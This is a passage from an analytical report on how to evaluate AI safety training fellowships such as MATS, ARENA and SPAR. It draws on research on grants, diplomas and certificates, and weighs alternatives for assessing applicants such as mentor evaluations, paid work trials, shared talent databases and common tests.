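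The method works best if small differences in score are weak evidence of differences in ability. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's review of 60 junior AI safety researchers, which compared early ratings of their promise with later ones. On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by only 0.05, but individual changes varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes followed a bell curve, nearly half of the ratings moved by more than a point.

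The two who performed best had initially received ratings of "somewhat above average" and "below average".

These figures imply that if two people's ratings change independently, someone who starts half a point behind has roughly a 40 percent chance of ending up ahead. The chance is about 30 percent for someone a full point behind and about 6 percent for someone three points behind. Thomas-Walters compared the order within a few points of a cutoff to a coin toss, which is too strong for a ten-point scale but about right for applicants who are almost tied. The review covers only one person's ratings, and some of the junior researchers may really have improved or fallen behind.

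*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives several reasons for such errors. Applications contain little information, and first-round reviewers for one AI doctoral program at Berkeley were expected to spend about ten minutes on each. Applicants also do better on a coding test if they happen to have solved a similar problem before. Beth Barnes, who went on to run an evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, thought they had probably missed the usual standard on the coding test for the MLAB bootcamp. Barnes got in anyway, and found while pair programming that they weren't much slower than people with better credentials.

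### Why programs would need to pool their data

The invented example has 100 applicants just above the cutoff and 100 just below it, far more than a single cohort would provide. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time and ARENA about 30. With 20 people on each side, the margin of error would be about 30 percentage points either way, so a program that raised the chance of a job by 15 points could easily appear to have no effect on it, or even to lower it.

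Evaluators would need about 165 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference between 34 and 49 percent. They would need more to estimate how outcomes rise with the score. Eight cohorts with 20 people on each side would come close to the minimum. Programs could combine their data by recording how far each applicant scored from the program's cutoff, since raw scores aren't comparable across programs.

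A pooled study would estimate an average effect across programs, so it couldn't show whether ARENA helps more than LASR Labs. It would also need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. But much of the other work would be easy, because LinkedIn profiles and publication records show what many applicants did next. Thomas-Walters recommended publishing the plan in advance and having someone classify the outcomes without knowing who got in.

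The result would apply mainly to people near the cutoff, so it would help a program decide whether to offer 70 places instead of 60, but not whether it should exist. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good said its courses were run mostly for the best three of 15 participants, who might have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that the best participants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Even so, helping one of them start an important project a year earlier could be worth more than finding jobs for several others.

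### Early grants and later success

Researchers have used cutoffs to study competitive grants, which resemble fellowships in some ways. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied recent PhDs who applied for a Dutch early-career grant of €250,000. The funder ranked the applicants and paid everyone above a fixed cutoff. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

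Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much other research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. Ten to 16 years after the competition, 28 percent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers. But their publications and citations did not jump at the cutoff. The grant evidently helped their careers without measurably improving their research.

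Losers were less likely than winners to get the funder's mid-career grant later, partly because fewer of them applied. Forty percent of losers applied, compared with 59 percent of winners. Ten percent of all losers and 26 percent of all winners got the grant, which means that 25 percent of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44 percent of the winners who applied. If losers had applied as often as winners, with the same 25 percent success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won. Applying less often therefore accounts for roughly five points of the 16-point gap. Reviewers may also have been impressed by the earlier grant, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

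Rejection also discourages people in AI safety. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* mentions people who gave up on the field after MATS rejected them. Bol and colleagues suggested telling rejected applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort and might persuade good ones to try again.

The benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for 14 programs at six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of early winners and 15 percent of losers later received more funding. Among those near the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Traag and colleagues concluded that early winners did better mainly because they applied again more often, and that reviewers didn't give them higher scores.

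A UK study also found that winners of early-career medical research awards later raised more research income than unsuccessful finalists, but published no more papers. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners with 406 of these finalists. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but there was no clear difference among men. The study adjusted for recorded differences such as age and earlier funding instead of comparing applicants just above and below a cutoff, so it can't rule out differences that only the selection panel saw.

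### Whether a narrow rejection can help

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to show that narrowly missing a grant improves scientists' later work. The study compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a large grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. A near miss raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH's grant system by about 12.6 percentage points. But among those who stayed, 16.1 percent of the papers by scientists who had narrowly missed were among the most cited 5 percent in their field over the next five years, compared with 13.3 percent of the winners' papers.

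The losers who stayed may have done better only because the weaker ones had left. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing winners with few highly cited papers until both groups had shrunk by the same proportion. The remaining losers still did better, so Wang and colleagues argued that rejection itself had improved the losers' work.

However, this test can make the losers look better even when rejection improved nobody. Suppose there are ten winners and ten losers, and each group has five excellent scientists and five good ones. Two winners leave for unrelated reasons, one excellent and one good. Four losers leave, all of them merely good, so five of the remaining six are excellent, or 83 percent. Removing two good scientists from the eight remaining winners leaves four excellent ones out of six, or 67 percent.

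Traag and colleagues thought something like this explained the result. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, they followed everyone near the cutoff, including those who never reapplied, and found that winners' and losers' later papers had about the same citation impact. The losers did better only among people who reapplied, and a reviewer of the paper read the supplementary results as showing this advantage at only one of the six funders. Many good researchers have been rejected from MATS, but there is little reason to think that a rejection makes someone a better researcher.

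### Diplomas and online certificates

Grants give people money as well as a credential, so a study of high-school diplomas comes closer to isolating the credential's effect. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compared the pay of workers who had barely passed the exams required for a diploma with that of workers who had barely failed. Both groups had been to school and knew about the same amount, so any difference in pay should come from the diploma itself. The study found little evidence of a difference.

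An earlier version of the paper, by Martorell and Clark (2010), used earnings records from Florida and Texas. Combining the two states, they could rule out that the diploma itself raises earnings by more than 5 or 6 percent. It could still raise them by less, and even 3 percent would be worth having over a working life. But people with diplomas earn much more than people without them, and the diploma itself can explain only a small part of that gap.

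An experiment with the online course provider Coursera found a larger benefit (Athey and Palikot, 2024, *The value of non-traditional credentials in the labor market*). The 880,000 participants had just earned certificates in technology or business, and either came from developing countries or had no college degree. Coursera messaged a random half of them to encourage them to add the certificate to LinkedIn, and let them do so in two clicks. Everyone had finished a course, so the groups differed in whether they displayed the credential, not in what they had learned.

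Athey and Palikot then examined the LinkedIn profiles of about 37,000 participants. The messages raised the share who displayed the certificate by 2.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 17 percentage points.) Over roughly the next year, the share reporting a new job rose by 1 percentage point from 17.3 percent, and the share reporting a job in technology or management rose by 1.2 percentage points from 12.7 percent.

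If the messages helped only by getting people to display their certificates, the whole gain came from the one person in 36 who displayed one because of the messages. Athey and Palikot estimated that displaying the certificate raised these people's chance of a technology or management job by 36 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 23 points. That is a surprisingly large benefit from adding a line to a profile. The messages also asked people whether they wanted to boost their careers, which may have led some to look for work. Athey and Palikot checked that the messages hadn't made the rest of people's profiles longer, but that check doesn't measure whether people applied for more jobs.

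The benefit was clearest for people with the poorest job prospects. The messages raised their chance of getting a new job by 1.3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for people with the best prospects. The second estimate is so uncertain that the true effects could be equal. Still, a certificate should matter most to people with little else to show employers, so a BlueDot certificate may help a self-taught applicant more than someone with a doctorate and several papers.

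### Which study is closest to a fellowship

The studies reach different results partly because they measured different things.

| Study | What one group had and the other lacked | Competitive selection | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bol and colleagues | A grant and its prestige | Yes | More later funding, no better research |
| Wang and colleagues | A grant and its prestige | Yes | Fewer people left, but losers who stayed had more highly cited papers |
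| Clark and Martorell | A diploma | No | Little or no gain in earnings |
| Athey and Palikot | Encouragement to display a certificate | No | Slightly more new jobs |

An employer may learn little from a diploma because most applicants have one and the employer can judge applicants from interviews or past work. A Coursera certificate may be the only evidence an employer in another country has of someone's skills. Grants also give winners resources, and winning one may encourage them to keep applying.

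The Dutch grants are the closest comparison to a selective fellowship such as MATS. Both select a few of many early-career applicants, pay them to do research, and give them a distinction that later selectors recognize. The Dutch results make it plausible that getting into MATS helps someone's career even if it doesn't improve their research. But Traag and colleagues found a much smaller benefit, which is a reason not to expect an effect as large as the Dutch one.

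Fellowships also offer months of close work with an experienced mentor, which these grants don't. Fellows may be changing fields, while the Dutch applicants already had PhDs. In the alumni survey, 72 percent of MATS respondents called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. MATS may therefore improve people's research more than a grant would, though none of these studies can show it.

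### Whether a graduate takes someone else's place

Even if a fellowship gets someone a job, it may not add anyone to the field. Thomas-Walters counted a placement as growth only if the person wouldn't otherwise have entered the field and nobody equally good would have filled the post. If a nonprofit with one opening hires a MATS fellow over an equally suited applicant because of the fellowship, it gains one researcher, just as it would have by hiring the other applicant.

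Comparing applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff can't show whether graduates took jobs that rejected applicants would otherwise have had, and it may exaggerate the program's benefit. Suppose that without the program, 40 of the 100 applicants just above the cutoff and 40 of the 100 just below it would have found jobs. The program gives its graduates an advantage, and they take ten jobs that would have gone to the group below. Now 50 of the admitted applicants and 30 of the rejected ones have jobs. The program seems to have raised the chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points, but the total number of people with jobs is still 80.

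Displacement is probably most common for junior research jobs, where fellowships produce many candidates and employers have too few senior staff to supervise them. It should be rarer for posts that employers can't fill. A graduate can create jobs by starting an organization. One respondent to the alumni survey said that Apollo Research "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". Such an organization can employ people who would otherwise have competed for posts elsewhere. Independent researchers don't take anyone's job, though they may use grants that could have supported someone else.

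A program can still be useful when it only changes who gets a job. The employer may get a better researcher, fill the post two months sooner, or save time on screening, even if the program taught its graduates nothing. These benefits come from selection, so an evaluation that counted only the treatment effect would miss them.

Employers are the best source of evidence on displacement. They could report how long posts stay open and how often they have to advertise again. Thomas-Walters also suggested asking hiring managers, at the time of each hire, who the other finalists were and what the managers would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. The program gained the employer a researcher if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but little if an equally good runner-up would have filled it.

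## Other ways to assess applicants without another program

Applicants take extra programs partly because selectors have few other ways to judge them. Employers and program organizers have suggested several alternatives, and some organizations already use parts of them.

### Structured evaluations from mentors

After its interviews in late 2025, MATS Research proposed that every fellow leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor. It would cover research taste (the ability to choose promising questions), speed of execution, communication and independence. Employers already value mentors' references, but they have to ask for each one, and each mentor decides what to mention. With a standard form, mentors would answer the same questions about every fellow and write each evaluation only once.

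MATS's mentors already score their fellows, but employers could misread the scores. In the summer 2025 cohort, the middle half of fellows had average ratings between 6.56 and 7.75 out of 10, according to MATS. A generous mentor could easily add the 1.2 points that separated the bottom quarter from the top quarter. One mentor has written that they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously deserved. An employer who didn't know this might think a 7 was a lukewarm rating.

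Scoring each skill separately may also add less than it seems to, because one overall factor explains at least 60 percent of the variation in MATS's four scores, compared with about 25 percent if the scores were unrelated. MATS found that a second factor explained another 21 to 23 percent, so mentors did make some distinctions, though MATS warned against reading much into them. Good fellows may be good at most things, but four high scores still give an employer something closer to one piece of evidence than four. Mentors could help by giving an example with each score, such as what the fellow did when an experiment failed.

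Employers would also need to know how many people the mentor has supervised. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so many mentors have few fellows to compare. Referees who write about several applicants to economics PhD programs have more influence on admissions than those who write about one, and their judgments are more informative. A new mentor's evaluation may likewise be much less informative than an experienced mentor's, even if both use the same form.

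### Four-week work trials

Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials designed only for hiring. They thought these trials would let them screen four to five times as many people but would produce less research.

A 12-week fellowship place has room for only three four-week trials in a row. To screen four or five times as many people, a supervisor would probably have to watch several at once and see less of each. Employers often find even three months too short to tell whether someone can do independent research, so a four-week trial is probably better at showing who clearly can't do the work or doesn't suit the organization.

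One MATS stream already does something similar. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda asked applicants for the winter 2026 cohort to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice. He planned to take about 32 of them into a paid, five-week online phase, with three weeks of part-time preparation followed by a full-time, two-week research sprint in pairs. He would then choose about eight for the 12-week fellowship, based largely on the sprint.

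Nanda therefore tries out four times as many people as he later supervises closely, which is possible because participants mostly direct their own work. In the summer 2025 round, eight to ten people who didn't advance wrote papers based on their sprints with Nanda's help, and five found other MATS mentors. But successful applicants still do the fellowship afterward, so the trial adds five weeks to the process. If other mentors start to look for people who took part, the trial will become another credential.

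Nanda warned that people with full-time jobs may struggle to make time for the trial, and four full-time weeks would be harder still. Many employees would have to take unpaid leave or resign for a job they might not get. Paying applicants would help, and at the MATS stipend rate for winter 2027, each would receive $6,400 for a four-week trial. An employer could try out three people for the stipend of one 12-week fellow.

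Shorter trials are easier to fit around a job. Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer* advert describes a paid trial of three to four days. But short tests can add up to a long process. One senior professional interviewed in 2026 went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

### Questions about what applicants have done

MATS's analysis of its summer 2026 admissions recommended replacing the checklist of earlier involvement with a question about what applicants had built, published or contributed. The autumn 2026 application seems to have come close to this. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes two medium-length essays about applicants' past work, projects and research, and about how they thought about AI safety. The account doesn't mention whether the checklist was still there. MATS had already asked about experience and motivation in the summer, so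 the essays may not have been a response to the recommendation.

Some evidence supports asking applicants about their past work. MATS called reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records its most consistent signal across cohorts. Asking about everything an applicant has made would let programs also give credit for software or a policy brief. SPAR already tells applicants to name the tools, models and projects they have worked with instead of writing "ML experience."

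These questions take little of an applicant's time, since MATS estimated one to two hours for the whole initial form in autumn 2026. But reviewers would need about 184 hours to read the 2,203 applications for summer 2026 at five minutes each, unless a language model graded them.

Applicants can also use language models to write their answers. MATS forbids this unless a particular test allows it, but it may be hard to detect. In summer 2026, many MATS streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 24 of the 393 people who took the test were flagged for misusing AI tools. They scored 64.2 on average, almost the same as the group graded highest, which averaged 64.4. Streams ranked only three of the 24, but without the flags many would have looked like excellent applicants.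 Nanda instead encourages applicants to use language models, because researchers use them too.

Some of the work that applicants describe will come from earlier programs, but a selector can still judge a SPAR project itself and compare it with one that someone did alone. Asking applicants to describe their work is less fair to people who have had little free time to build anything.

### Shared records and near-miss applicants

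Programs could also share what they already know about applicants. Akshyae (2026), who was recruiting for Frame, a communications fellowship, complained about how many steps it took to get the names of suitable people who had applied to another organization, even though they had all agreed to let that organization share their profiles. They would then have to apply to Frame and answer some of the same questions again.

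To make this easier, Kairos, which runs SPAR, is building Talent Commons, a shared database of program participants and job applicants. In 2026, Kairos said it was piloting the database with several organizations in the United States and expected to expand it soon. Kairos' *Head of Talent Operations* advert names MATS, GovAI and Horizon as the kind of programs that would use it to find people. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover all its projects, including Talent Commons, for two years.

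Kairos describes the database as "consent-first." People will be able to see everything on their profile, add to it and leave at any time. Kairos also planned access controls and a log of how people use the data. Kairos doesn't explain in its announcement whether someone could correct or remove a selector's unfavorable comment. If most applicants have a profile, people may also be less free to leave, because employers may wonder why they don't have one.

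The main danger is that one program's mistake will hurt an applicant's chances at every other program. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, the first program rejected 50 strong people and 855 others. If a second program assessed all 905 independently and just as accurately, it would admit 25 of the strong ones. If it saw the rejections and turned everyone away, it would admit none. The second program would be tempted to do this because only 5.5 percent of the rejected group are strong, compared with 10 percent of the original applicants.

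Recording the evidence about applicants would do less harm than recording the decisions made about them. Selectors who could see an applicant's work test could disagree with the program that rejected the applicant, as Astra can when it reuses MATS coding scores. Old results should also expire, because people improve.

Shared records could most help applicants who were narrowly rejected, because a CV doesn't show how close they came. The readiness grid's author suggested that a program with too few places could refer these applicants directly to another program, but doubted that organizations would trust each other's recommendations enough. Some organizations already do part of this. Horizon Accelerator puts its best rejected applicants on talent lists and invites them to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington. GovAI runs a referral pipeline, and its *Talent Program Manager* advert mentions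 expanding the pipeline as a possible project.

### A common assessment

One person in the 2026 interviews suggested learning from the US government's Presidential Management Fellows program. People with graduate degrees in any subject took a single national assessment of whether they could write, analyze a problem, make recommendations and communicate well. Every federal agency recognized the result, and people an agency hired had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. President Carter created the program in 1977, and President Trump ordered its end in February 2025.

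Passing the assessment didn't guarantee a job, because an agency still had to choose the person. But the agencies were all part of the federal government, which could set common rules for them. Nobody can require Redwood, GovAI and Anthropic to accept the same test. A donor would probably also have to fund a shared test, since competing employers would share the benefit.

MATS's research taste test is a small version of the idea, because many streams with different mentors used the same results. Streams ranked 47 percent of the people in the top grade and 12 percent of those in the lowest. The test had an AUC of 0.634 for predicting who got ranked, about the same as the composite score's 0.624 among the same people. The two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so using both should predict better than either alone, with an AUC of about 0.68 if the scores roughly follow bell curves.

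These figures don't show that the test identifies good researchers. Reviewers apparently saw the results, so the test may have predicted their rankings partly by influencing them. The test was also optional for streams, and people who took it had higher composite scores than those who didn't.

Employers also want different skills. MATS found that streams studying how AI models work internally favored mathematics and research skills, while streams working on how to control and oversee AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills. An employer would therefore need a separate score for each skill rather than a single pass mark. And if everyone relied on one test, a person who did badly would lose many opportunities at once, so applicants would need frequent chances to retake it.

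### Direct entry

Programs can also admit people with no earlier experience in the field. Several, including MATS, already require none, and for autumn 2026 MATS said it was looking for people whom traditional routes might overlook. MATS says it assesses applicants to its residency for experienced researchers on the quality of their work instead of the titles or credentials on their CVs.

There are few figures on who gets into these programs. Nanda reported that five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience in his area, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how AI models work internally. Some of them may have done other AI safety work, and he had seen the fellows do research before choosing them. MATS hasn't published a similar figure for its other streams.

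The applicant who joined the OpenAI stream in autumn 2026 had no AI safety experience on their résumé, but they had written a first-author paper on automated planning and two mathematics papers, one with a well-known co-author. They were also interning at a large technology company. Direct entry may therefore replace AI safety credentials with academic ones, which are harder for many people to get.

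Applying directly still took this person 35 to 40 hours. They spent 20 to 25 of those hours answering 14 questions for nine streams, eight of which rejected them, and later thought three to five streams would have been enough. The total is still far less than the 290 to 500 hours of unpaid work on the longer path described earlier. But MATS recommends SPAR and ARENA to people who want to strengthen an application, so applying directly may not work for someone without research experience.

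### Costs and independence

The proposals differ in who does the extra work and in how much they rely on earlier selectors.

| Proposal | Cost to applicants | Cost to selectors | Independence from earlier admissions decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured mentor evaluations | Almost none | Low for employers; some time for mentors | Partial, since mentors often chose the fellow and only fellows get one |
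| Four-week work trials | A month, with pay | High: pay and supervision | High for anyone who gets a trial |
| Questions about past work | An hour or two | Moderate: reading or grading | Fairly high, though programs help people produce work |
| Shared records | Very low | Low for each user; high to build | Low for decisions, higher for work and test results |
| Common assessment | A few hours, once | Low for each user; high to design | High, but all users share the test's mistakes |
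| Direct entry | Varies; 35–40 hours in one case | High: more applicants to assess | High |

Mentor evaluations have most of the strengths of a past program as evidence. They draw on months of observed work, an employer can easily confirm them, and they take little time to read. But they can't help someone who has never been admitted to a fellowship. A common assessment would save selectors time and be easy to verify, and anyone could take it. Shared records also save time and are easy to verify if they contain actual test results, but they mostly cover people who have already applied somewhere.

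Work trials still provide a chance to observe applicants, but employers would have to do the observing themselves and would only have the resources to do it for a shortlist. They could make that shortlist with little effort by asking applicants about past work, which doesn't favor people who have completed more programs. Direct entry lets people apply without a credential, but it gives selectors no new evidence, so they would need to combine it with one of the other methods.
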